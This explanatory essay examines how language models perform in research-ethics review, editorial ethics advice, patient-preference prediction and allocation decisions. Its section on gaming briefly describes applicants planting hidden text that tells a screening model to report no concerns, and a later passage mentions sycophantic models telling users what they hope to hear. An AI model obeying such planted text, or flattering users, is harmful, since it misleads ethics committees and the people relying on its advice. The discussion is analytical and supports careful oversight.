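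Mistakes in a literature search can be dangerous, even though the task also looks clerical. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, describe the death of Ellen Roche in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate review of earlier publications on the drug's risks. If a model searches the literature for a committee and wrongly reports that a drug has no known dangers, the committee may have no reason to look again. Invented references are also a danger. Robinson (2026), in *Generative AI in animals in science*, a letter from the chair of Britain's Animals in Science Committee to a minister, warned that a single one could have disastrous consequences if it helped to justify a licence.

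The reminder study involves no drug, blood sample or extra visit, only an ordinary text message, so a model that sorts proposals by such features would probably recommend the lightest review. But half the patients would get a message that names a sexual health clinic, which could be dangerous for a few of them. The model can safely check the file for missing documents and suggest issues to a committee that will read it anyway, but its output should not determine how closely people read the file. The committee could adopt a fixed rule that studies involving sexual health, violence or children always get a full review, whatever the model recommends.

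### Tests of document checks

A model that checks documents must report their contents accurately. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested this with a fictional cancer trial that Japan's health ministry had published for training reviewers. They wrote instructions for extracting the trial's aims and background, its design, and the risks and benefits that the protocol and the consent form each described. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) performed each of the four tasks ten times.

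GPT-4o got the aims and background completely right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three. Their answers in the remaining runs were partly right. Both models completed the other three tasks correctly every time. In one small error that could matter in a drug trial, the output shortened "trastuzumab BS", a biosimilar (a near-copy of the original medicine), to "trastuzumab".

These figures come from one protocol, so ten correct runs show that the model was consistent on that protocol but don't show that it would succeed on others. A single researcher judged all the outputs. The instructions also told the models which numbered sections to read for the risks and benefits. With these detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants every time. When Fukataki and colleagues simply asked it to extract the benefits, it listed between three and eight. The longer lists included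 the protection of personal information, which is a safeguard, not a benefit.

Even perfect extraction finds only the risks that the researcher wrote down. Fukataki and colleagues did not test ethical judgment but plan to.

Comparing a document with an official standard is harder, since the model also has to notice what is missing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. The models answered 32 standard questions about each, which were based on the requirements of Britain's Health Research Authority. Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and made up the least information. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% of ChatGPT's and 45.2% of Copilot's.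 Claude was also the fastest, averaging about seven minutes, while Copilot took 23.

An answer rated "very good" did not necessarily detect a problem, and six applications are too few to represent the range a committee sees. All three products have since changed. But they performed differently enough that a committee cannot assume its own tool will do as well as one that someone else tested.

Hosseini and colleagues describe a test at the University of Pittsburgh, where researchers used OpenAI and Gemini models to look for common errors in animal research applications before experts reviewed them. On average, at least 80% of the errors the models reported were real, but this measure, called precision, does not count the errors they missed. The models also had trouble with tables, including those that classify the animals' pain and distress. Reviewers need that classification to judge whether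 the experiment is acceptable.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and a language model checked their answers to the conference's questions about research standards. In a survey afterwards, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Their most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. Such errors mattered less here because authors could ignore bad comments and the assistant did not decide whether papers were accepted.

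### Tests of issue-flagging

In the best-known test of whether models can find ethical problems in research proposals, researchers gave four models seven cases. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan summarise the test in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024) and conclude that models could help to pre-screen proposals. The researchers asked each model about topics including who should be eligible, which participants were vulnerable, what the consent form should say and whether a placebo was justified. Every model found several issues in every case. With a single prompt, the models sometimes missed an unsuitable placebo group, a risk to participants or a way to reduce a risk. Further prompts improved their answers.

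The improvement depends on someone already suspecting that the placebo is a problem and asking a second question about it. In real screening, nobody has read the file yet, so nobody knows which second question to ask. A committee can get around this by asking the same detailed questions about every proposal, but the questions will cover only the problems it has thought of.

The seven cases were simulated high-risk proposals, so the study gives little idea of how often models would raise false alarms about harmless ones. The sample is also too small to estimate a detection rate. Even if a model had found the main problem in all seven, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 65%.

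In another study by the same researchers, ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard answered questions about ten cases that an IRB might face. The tools identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that nobody evaluated the quality of these assessments. They add that the risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and that none of the tools could consistently handle the rules on how many and what kinds of members must be present for a decision.

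A better test would include harmless proposals and vary how visible the problems are in the others. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) varied visibility by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fictional protocols with flawed methods, where the flaw was either blatant or had to be inferred from a realistic description. In a similar test using the reminder study, the blatant version would mention that some patients live with violent partners, while the subtle version would mention only that the clinic uses the phone number on the registration form.

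### EthicAlly and help before submission

*EthicAlly*, the prototype for the social sciences and humanities, advises researchers rather than doing the committee's work. Its developer, Steph Grohmann, heads an ethics committee in Austria, where the law requires ethics review for medical research but not for social science. A researcher enters the field, the country and the proposal. The system sends these to Claude Sonnet 4 with a long set of instructions and, within about a minute, returns a report with likely problems, suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The instructions cover principles that apply to every study, such as informed consent, and considerations that apply only to some, such as whether participants would rather be named than anonymous.

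Grohmann had Claude write the first version of these instructions, reasoning that the model might be best able to identify what information it needs. The paper does not compare Claude's version with instructions written by a person.

To test the system, Grohmann asked ChatGPT-4o to write 25 fictional proposals, each containing a particular ethical problem. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward about their recovery. The proposal included a proper consent form and a promise that refusing would not affect anyone's care, but EthicAlly flagged the risk that patients who depend on the surgeon may not feel free to refuse. The proposal it missed involved offering homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann saw this as an attempt to make them conform to social norms, but accepted that many human reviewers would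 also have considered it benign.

This result is promising for flagging ethical issues, but with 25 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The test proposals, which a model wrote around a single planted problem each, may also be easier for another model to analyse than a long proposal written by a researcher. None of them was designed to be harmless, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some of the advice was also questionable. For the surgeon's study of people who had just had a joint replaced, EthicAlly suggested considering whether to exclude patients whose pain medication might impair their judgment. This could remove many of the patients whose experience matters most.

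The system is low stakes in the sense above when researchers use it before submission, because a committee will still read the proposal. But Grohmann also wants to help researchers who have no suitable committee. A sociologist without one who gets a risk score of 1 may simply start the study, and the score then serves as approval in practice, despite EthicAlly's disclaimer. The tool is most useful where ethics support is scarce, but the risks it misses are also most likely to affect participants there.

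### The Chat-IRB proposal

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose something more ambitious, a language model adapted to the work of a particular committee. An institution would build it in these steps:

1. collect past applications, decision letters, minutes, policies and laws
2. choose a general model, perhaps one that runs on the institution's own computers
3. train it further, first on research ethics in general and then on the committee's own records
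4. connect it to a searchable store of documents, so that it can look up the relevant ones before answering
5. test it against past decisions
6. keep comparing its output with the committee's decisions, and train it on the differences

The model would screen new applications and suggest a route for each, write a preliminary report on the risks and benefits, compare proposed decisions with earlier ones, and answer members' questions during a meeting. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decisions. A post about the proposal, also called *Chat-IRB?*, separates "mundane" uses, such as summaries and pre-review screening, from more substantive ones that can influence the committee's judgment. Pre-review screening fits both categories if uses are judged by the consequences of wrongly clearing an application: it is mundane when it checks for missing forms, but substantive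 when it suggests that a study is exempt.

The most useful part of the proposal may be using the model to find the committee's past decisions. If members asked an earlier researcher to remove a clinic's name from text messages, they should know this when they review the reminder study. A model can find the old decision without being good at moral reasoning, and anyone can open the file to check it. Comparing the two cases can also reveal unintended inconsistencies.

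Training on past decisions is more problematic. A committee that has approved every text message study for ten years may have overlooked the danger of shared phones each time, and the model would learn to treat such studies as acceptable. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the records may contain blind spots and propose audits to find them. But their audit compares the model's output with the committee's final decision, which members may have reached after reading that output. If the model's report omits the shared phones and the members follow it, the audit will count the case as a success. To measure how often the model misses a problem, the committee would need some decisions from members who had not seen the model's report.

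They also hope members can check a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out before answering. Grohmann objects that these steps do not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

The proposal does not include a test of such a system, and it calls for pilot studies. Existing products are a poor substitute. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary 2024 review of 42 generative AI applications for research protocols. Only four had special training for IRB work, one of them on a single consent form, and only five could describe what an IRB does, what research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires. In late 2025 Seah told Kusterbeck that IRBs were not yet using generative AI for their reviews. Seah expected commercial IRBs to be the first to do so.

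Grohmann counts Chat-IRB among proposals to automate ethics review partly or completely. That description seems too harsh because the plan leaves every final decision to people, but it would fit an office that accepted the model's "exempt" labels without reading the files.

### What happens to 1,000 proposals

Suppose a committee receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 have a serious problem. A model screens them and flags 90% of the proposals with a serious problem (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the others (its specificity).

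| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19%, are right. The share is low because serious problems are rare, not because the model is especially bad. It catches most of the 50 bad proposals, but its modest error rate on the 950 sound ones produces 190 false flags. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in four out of five flagged files may start to read them less carefully.

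Over 99% of the files the model cleared are sound, but 95% of all the proposals were sound to begin with, so clearing every one would have been right 95% of the time. The most important figure is the five problems among the 765 cleared files. If the whole committee still reads every file, it has its usual chance of finding each of the five, but if the 765 studies start at once, five of them put people at serious risk.

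A fair comparison must also count the problems the committee misses without the model. Suppose members catch 80% of serious problems when they read every file, so they miss ten of the 50. If they read only the flagged files, and no more carefully than before, they miss nine of the 45 problems in those files. Adding the five in files the model cleared makes 14. But they now have less than a quarter as many files to read. If the extra time helps them catch at least 40 of the 45, or 89%, they do at least as well as before. A badly overworked committee might manage this. A committee that was already careful has less to gain, and a hospital that uses the model to cut staff would lose the extra time.

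The committee could check the cleared pile by reading a random sample. If it reads *n* of the 765 files, the chance that all five problems escape the sample is roughly

(1 − *n*/765)⁵

For a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, auditors have to read about 345 files, or 45% of the unflagged files. Together with the 235 flagged files, people would then read 580 of the 1,000. On average, the audit would find only about two of the five problems. If auditors recognise only 80% of the problems they see, they need to read about 430 files for the same 95% chance.

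Smaller audits can be badly misleading. A sample of 50 cleared files has only a 29% chance of including any of the five problems, so the committee would probably find nothing and might conclude that the model was safe. Rarer problems are even harder to find. If only ten of the 1,000 proposals had a serious problem, the model would on average clear one of them among 793 files, and the committee would have to read about 750 of those files to have a 95% chance of finding it.

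It takes less work to test the model on old proposals with known problems before using it. If it flags 45 of 50, its true sensitivity is probably between 79% and 96%, or two to 11 misses a year in the example. This test also has a gap, because the old files record only the problems that somebody noticed. If the committee never noticed the problem of shared phones, for example, the test will not count it as a miss when the model overlooks it too.

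The committee can also set the model to flag more proposals. With a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50%, it would flag 524 proposals and clear 476, one of which would have a serious problem. People would have to read more than half the proposals, which is sensible if a missed problem could injure someone. If people will read the cleared proposals properly anyway, the committee may prefer fewer false alarms.

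### Confidentiality, local knowledge and gaming

A research proposal can contain more sensitive information than the published study. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an application that names a tribal community or an institution, whose names the paper would omit to protect participants. Pasting the application into a commercial chatbot may breach that confidentiality before the research begins. EthicAlly asks users to remove identifying information and to agree that the proposal will go to servers outside the European Union. Removing names helps, but a clinic can still be identified if the proposal describes it as the only sexual health clinic in a small town.

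An institution can run a model on its own computers, as both Hosseini and colleagues and the Chat-IRB proposal suggest. This gives it control over the data, but paying for equipment and maintenance staff may use up the savings. Confidentiality also makes errors harder to discover than in a published paper, which readers can criticise. Almost nobody outside the committee sees a proposal, so if the reviewers miss a model's mistake, it may be discovered only when someone is hurt.

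The objection about local knowledge is that committees sit inside particular institutions because what counts as a reasonable risk, or as a free choice, depends partly on who the participants are and how they live. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that this is especially true of social risks, such as damage to a person's reputation, which are harder to measure than a drug's side effects. They suggest that a model could propose protections, such as giving participants the researcher's contact details in a form that family and friends will not recognise as connected with research. The researcher in the reminder study could use this advice. But a model can adapt it to local conditions only if someone has recorded them, and the receptionists may be the only people who know that couples often fill in the clinic's form together.

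Committees would also have to expect applicants to adapt, and many applicants already write with AI. Thomas Harter, who chairs an American hospital's IRB, told Kusterbeck that members had begun to see protocols that did not sound like the research team's work, and his IRB now asks about AI use on its application form. Harter also said that researchers can rely on the IRB to catch errors while the IRB relies on them to have got the science right. If both sides also saw a model's favorable assessment of the proposal, each would become even more confident in the other.

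Hosseini and colleagues warn that reviews may become too favourable if applicants and committees use models from the same company. This could happen without any cheating. In the example above, suppose every applicant first runs the proposal through the committee's own model. The model flags 45 of the 50 serious problems. Applicants fix 25 of these and only reword the other 20 until the flag disappears. The committee then receives 25 proposals with serious problems, and its model clears them all. Participants are still better off than if nobody had used the model, because half the problems are gone. But the committee's screening now adds nothing, and the 90% sensitivity it measured on old proposals no longer applies.

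Deliberate gaming is also easy. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could improve the NeurIPS assistant's assessment by inventing justifications for their answers. An applicant might likewise write that "the team has assessed all risks to patients' privacy". A model may accept that claim, whereas an experienced reviewer would ask to see the assessment. A document can also contain hidden text that instructs the model to report no concerns. The committee can strip out hidden text, but it has no equally simple defence against plausible false claims. Gaming does little harm if the model only adds issues to the committee's own list, because the applicant still has to satisfy the members. Applicants have more to gain from it when nobody else will read the proposals that the model clears.

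### Routine questions from editors and researchers

People often seek advice about a single question in research ethics rather than a whole proposal. Journal editors, for instance, can take a dispute to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members discuss anonymised cases and suggest what to do. In *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 for advice on 12 authorship cases that COPE had discussed in 2020. They scored the responses from 1 to 5 on several qualities, partly by comparing them with COPE's advice.

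Both models scored a perfect 5 for advice an editor could act on. They did worse at identifying the ethical issues, where Gemini averaged 3.91 and DeepSeek 3.82. An editor could therefore receive clear, practical steps that address the wrong problem. Gemini's score for identifying issues was 3.55 with a minimal prompt and 4.09 with more detailed ones, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

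Some of the models' additions were useful, such as training editors to calm angry authors, but others were risky. In one case, a journal could not reach any of an accepted paper's authors, and Gemini, given the minimal prompt, suggested that publishing might be acceptable if the paper dealt with an urgent threat to public health. In another, someone claimed to have done much of the statistical analysis for a published article without getting credit, but had no written agreement. DeepSeek proposed adding a temporary editorial note to the article, which could damage the authors' reputation before anyone had established the facts. Both models also tended to miss legal points, such as whether the authors had signed a publishing agreement.

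The scores call for some caution because the two researchers who designed the study also did the scoring, and the cases had been online for years, so the models may have seen COPE's advice in training. COPE's answer is also not always the only reasonable one. Still, the results suggest that here too, how much an editor relies on a model should depend on the consequences. An editor can safely ask a model to explain the usual authorship criteria or draft a neutral letter to both sides. Before retracting an article, naming someone as an author or publishing a note about misconduct, the editor should check the rules and ask someone with experience.

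The routine question that matters most may be whether a project needs ethics review at all. The clinic's manager might want to try two versions of the reminder for a month and ask a model whether she needs approval. It could reasonably reply that clinics often test small improvements to their service without a research ethics committee. Whether this applies to her depends on local rules, what she plans to do with the results and perhaps whether she intends to publish them. If the model wrongly tells her that she needs approval, she spends an afternoon on an unnecessary form, but if it wrongly tells her that she doesn't, no committee will see the plan and be able to correct the mistake. She can use the model to draft a short description of the project, but she should send it to the research office for an answer.

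## Whether a language model may make or settle an ethical decision

A model makes a decision when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, and settles one when a person approves the output without judging the case. If a committee starts every study that a model has cleared, the model in effect decides which studies are safe. A decision can also pass to a model without anyone planning it. Suppose the nurse at the sexual health clinic, whose patient refuses to tell his partner about his infection, asks a model whether to tell the partner and follows its recommendation. She signs the record, but the model has settled the decision, because she would have signed just as readily if it had recommended the opposite.

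### The case for relying on a recommendation

One philosophical proposal for such reliance predates today's chatbots. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the premise that people often lack the time to find the facts, make judgments that conflict with principles they sincerely hold, and fail to act on the judgments they reach. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of. Authorities imposed military quarantines when plague broke out in Zaire and India in the 1990s, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

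The advisor would work like this:

1. The user states her values, or answers questions from which the software infers them.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter for those values.
3. It ranks the options by how well they fit.
4. The user accepts the top option, chooses another or reconsiders her values.

A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice might learn that she should give away half her income and conclude that she is not a strict utilitarian. A panel of moral experts would set limits, such as barring the advisor from recommending killing or stealing. The proposal adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would apply the user's own values.

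Current models fall short of this because a change in wording alone can reverse their answers. They may also give the user's values too little weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) added statements of a patient's values to clinical cases, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, and asked GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for recommendations. The models always acknowledged the values but changed their recommendations only modestly. A small change can be right when the medical facts strongly favour one treatment, but a patient who sees her values mentioned in the reply may wrongly assume they shaped the advice.

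Another reason to rely on a model is that some people have no ethicist to consult, such as care home staff at three in the morning or a daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home. The model should be compared with what they would do without it, which may be to guess. Even a model that is often wrong could be better than guessing. However, this argument supports asking a model for considerations and missing facts at least as well as it supports following its verdict.

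### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The case for relying on a model is better when part of the question is factual. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults cannot make their own decisions when key medical choices arise. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for them, and in many countries must choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. A model might help answer the factual question, but it cannot establish the moral claim.

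When it was medically unclear which treatment was best, surrogates predicted what patients would want only slightly better than chance, according to research cited in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted tube feeding to continue. An earlier proposal was to predict a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age and background, but critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose training a language model further on material about the patient, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Using it would be voluntary, and at least at first, surrogates with legal authority would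 decide what role its prediction should play.

The closest thing to a test of the proposal used simpler models. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. That is encouraging, but the model was still wrong about roughly three in ten people on a single yes/no question. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposal's supporters say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

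Such a system is hard to test because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether the prediction is right. Researchers can compare predictions with healthy people's answers about imagined situations, but people's preferences may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A clinician told Harvard Gazette (2025) that some people with devastating injuries, even quadriplegia, report a better quality of life a year later than before. A model could therefore accurately reflect what a young man used to say about losing his legs and still mislead his family about what he would want after living with the loss.

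Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the use of a personalised predictor. If the patient's messages reveal her wishes, the family should read the messages. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text, possibly in the patient's own style, and the family cannot tell that the result is a guess. Marchegiani would instead have an AI system find and quote the relevant statements, with their dates and contexts, and leave relatives and clinicians to interpret them. The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many weak clues can add up to good evidence even if no single message settles the matter. But the husband and parents can argue about a message they have all read, whereas they cannot check how a model combined a thousand clues.

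A model's prediction of a patient's wishes is much safer while the patient can still correct it. Ballantyne and Style suggest, according to Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper, that the model could draft an advance directive (a record of the treatment someone would want). The patient would then edit and approve the draft, so the decision would be their own.

### Reliability in serious decisions

Four arguments against letting a model decide often appear together: models are unreliable, people who defer to them lose moral understanding, nobody can answer for the decision, and the people it affects have a claim to a human decision. Better models would weaken the argument about reliability, and they could help with moral understanding if people used them to examine reasons. But greater accuracy would do little to make anyone answerable for the decision or to satisfy the claim to a human one.

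In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They compared the answers with those people had given in earlier studies. When one patient was preferable in every respect, typically over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When each patient was preferable in some respects, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected.

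One experiment asked people and language models to choose between patients who varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally gave age the most weight, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger heavy drinker whose cancer was in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

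The models also showed little indecision. In a set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's. Models seldom chose to flip a coin when that was an option, and seldom said that both patients deserved the kidney or that they needed more information. Training four smaller models on the choices of 132 people made them express indecision more often, but over 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

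A model that disagrees with the majority may still be right, especially since the participants had no specified medical training and real allocation depends on many other factors. Hesitation can also be unwise. Hosseini suggested to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility. Dickerson and colleagues defend the fairness of comparing many people with repeated answers from one model, on the grounds that a single model would answer repeatedly if hospitals used it. This is a good defence, because a model with a fixed priority will reject the same patient every time, whereas a hundred doctors who weigh drinking differently will not all reject her.

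*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with five physicians on 44 yes/no cases about patient autonomy, covering matters such as consent, confidentiality and refusing treatment. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses to go to hospital. He is distressed but fully oriented. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of the physicians.

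| Model | Agreement at first (of 44) | Kappa at first | Agreement after prompt changes (of 44) | Kappa after prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0.00 | 38 | 0.73 |

At first, the models agreed with each other (kappa 0.73) far more than with the physicians, so a clinician who consulted all three could have taken their agreement as confirmation of a wrong answer.

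Mugu and colleagues kept changing the prompts until agreement stopped rising, then reported the improvement on the same 44 cases. New cases would have been a fairer test. Some changes also gave the model the consideration it had missed. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the child needs an operation that is not an emergency. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed. Its answer changed to no after the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which a surgeon would think to ask only after noticing the problem.

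*Can a Chatbot Be a Medical Surrogate?* (Harshe, Goodman and Agarwal, 2025) compared five models with one ethicist, co-author Goodman, on three scenarios. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes the answers. In the first scenario, a patient refuses robotic surgery, but the surgeon no longer trusts her own skill without the robot. All five models accepted conventional surgery as a legitimate option, but Goodman said the patient should have the standard robotic operation or go to another hospital.

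The second scenario was about withdrawing care from a dying patient who could not decide and had not named a surrogate. All the models' answers opposed letting AI decide alone and recommended leaving the decision to the doctors or an ethics committee. These were the wrong people to decide. Goodman said that only a surrogate could make the decision, and that the law typically requires hospitals to find one among family and friends. When the models were asked whether a chatbot could itself be a surrogate, four rejected the idea and the fifth changed the subject. Goodman was more open to it, provided that the chatbot conveyed the patient's likely wishes and not its own opinion.

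Three scenarios and one expert are too few to show how often models go wrong, and all the models in these studies are now old. The best reply to the argument that models are too unreliable is that people are unreliable too, so a model only needs to do better than whoever would otherwise decide. For questions with an agreed answer, such as who must consent to a child's operation, a good record on new cases could show that a model does better. For contested choices, such as the kidney case, researchers first have to say what a better decision would be, and people disagree about that.

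### Moral understanding and deference

Suppose the model tells the nurse not to inform the partner, and it is right. If she believes this only because the model said so, she is relying on what philosophers call pure moral testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that it seems fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but odd to trust her about whether eating them is wrong. McGrath (2009), in *The puzzle of pure moral deference*, sees this oddness as a problem for the view that there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, it is hard to see why we should not learn them from someone who knows them.

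Hills answers that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the clinic should keep the secret can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both in a similar case, such as one where the partner is pregnant. A nurse who has only the verdict cannot do these things. Hills adds that even if the nurse does the right thing, her action lacks moral worth because she did not do it for the reasons that make it right.

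This objection applies even to a perfectly reliable adviser, so a more accurate model would not remove it. But *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity differently, arguing that moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better placed to know than oneself. If so, deferring to a model with a proven record of better judgment would be less suspicious.

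Hills accepts that deference is sometimes right. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who should therefore trust women who tell him that certain men are sexist. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) goes further, accepting that relying on testimony is often less than ideal but arguing that disregarding a reliable source would be no better. This seems to be the best reply, because if the nurse's own judgment would expose the partner to serious harm, her better understanding would do little to make up for it.

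A user can also get reasons from a model and assess them, which Hills counts as taking advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the listener takes part instead of simply deferring. Asking a model for reasons does not guarantee that the user will take part, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that advice swayed people even without an argument. The nurse could test her understanding by closing the chat and explaining the decision to a colleague. If she can also say what would change if the partner were pregnant, she has probably understood it. Understanding matters more for someone who will face such cases for years and risks deskilling than for someone making a single decision.

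### Answering for the decision

Months later, the patient may demand to know why the clinic revealed his infection. A model can draft the reply, but it cannot lose a licence, pay compensation or promise how the clinic will act in future. If the nurse only approved the model's recommendation, she cannot give him reasons of her own, and she may be blamed for a judgment she did not make.

A clinic could take responsibility for a language model's errors, as hospitals already do for their equipment, but it would find it harder to give a patient the reasons for a decision. When a laboratory analyser gives a wrong result, the hospital explains how it tested the equipment and compensates the patient. A clinic could do the same for a language model, and so could the company that sells it if the law required this. But telling a patient that the system is right in 95% of cases would only explain why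 the clinic bought it, not why his secret mattered less than his partner's health.

However, people should not demand more of a model than of a person. Earp and colleagues point out that we accept a relative's report of what a patient wanted even if the relative cannot explain it, and that many patients cannot explain their own preferences. This argument is persuasive when a model predicts a patient's wishes, because the reasons for those wishes belong to the patient. But a clinic that overrides a patient's wishes needs reasons it can defend to that patient. More accurate models would mean fewer complaints from such patients, and models whose explanations reliably showed how they reached an answer would help the clinic respond. Somebody with authority would still have to adopt those reasons as the clinic's own.

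### The claim to a human or collective decision

A defendant is still entitled to a jury even if a computer predicts guilt more accurately. Similarly, patients waiting for a kidney can reasonably want a say in whether drinking should count against them. Dickerson told Fetzer that when there is no single correct answer, people recognise the ambiguity and build the results of open debate into how they allocate things. A model that returns one confident answer can hide that there was anything to debate. Dickerson and colleagues warn that this could suppress minority views and make decisions harder to contest.

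Transplant systems already use formulas to rank patients, and few people think a doctor's personal judgment would be fairer. This shows that patients sometimes have a claim to a public rule, made by an accountable body, that they can read and challenge, rather than to a human decision in each case. A computer may apply that rule. A language model's weighting of a patient's age against their drinking is different, because no such body has chosen it, nobody can look it up, and the next version may change it.

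People can also give up the claim. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that surrogates often do not know patients' wishes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, by contrast, a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, although 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. Some also feared that predictors might be used to deny patients expensive care. Consent covers only the person who gives it, so the nurse's patient could agree to let a model decide about his own treatment but not about what his partner may know. Better accuracy might persuade more people to consent, but the model's decisions would still not bind those who refuse.

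### Asking for a recommendation after deciding

The nurse can reach her own decision and write down her reasons before she asks a model for a recommendation. This is a middle course between ignoring the recommendation and obeying it. By the time she reads it, she has already weighed the case herself and has her own view to compare it with.

A simple calculation shows how much weight the comparison deserves. Suppose the question has a right answer, the nurse finds it 80% of the time and the model 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 62% of cases, and when they do, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the nurse is right is

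(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

If the model disagrees with her, she should be less confident than before, but she is still more likely to be right than the model, so she has reason to check her answer again but not to switch to the model's. If she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

If the model were right 90% of the time, her chance of being right after a disagreement would fall to 31%. If only accuracy mattered, she should then follow the model. But she would still need reasons she understood and could give to the patient, so she should check the model's output for a fact or argument she had missed. If the output mentions that the partner may be pregnant, she can find out whether that is true and decide again. If it contains nothing new and only gives more weight to the partner's health than she did,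 she has learned that the case is close and should take it to a colleague or the ethics committee.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that a system could display several plausible recommendations with their frequencies, and record when it declines to choose. This would make disagreement visible. The frequencies would need careful labelling, because a user might read "70% recommend disclosure" as 70% of ethicists when it means 70% of a model's answers.

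### Private moral advice

Some objections to relying on a model matter less when a user is deciding something personal, such as whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is cheating. The decision is his to make, and he will have to answer for it to his friend. But he has no committee to consult and nobody to review the model's answer, so a bad recommendation could damage the friendship. A sycophantic model may also tell him what he hopes to hear.

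Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that people are poor judges of advice. In experiments with a word search game, players coached by the top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers. The article also describes a 2023 study in which participants tended to follow a model's moral advice but did not believe that it had swayed them. A user who thinks he is only collecting ideas may therefore already be deferring to the model.

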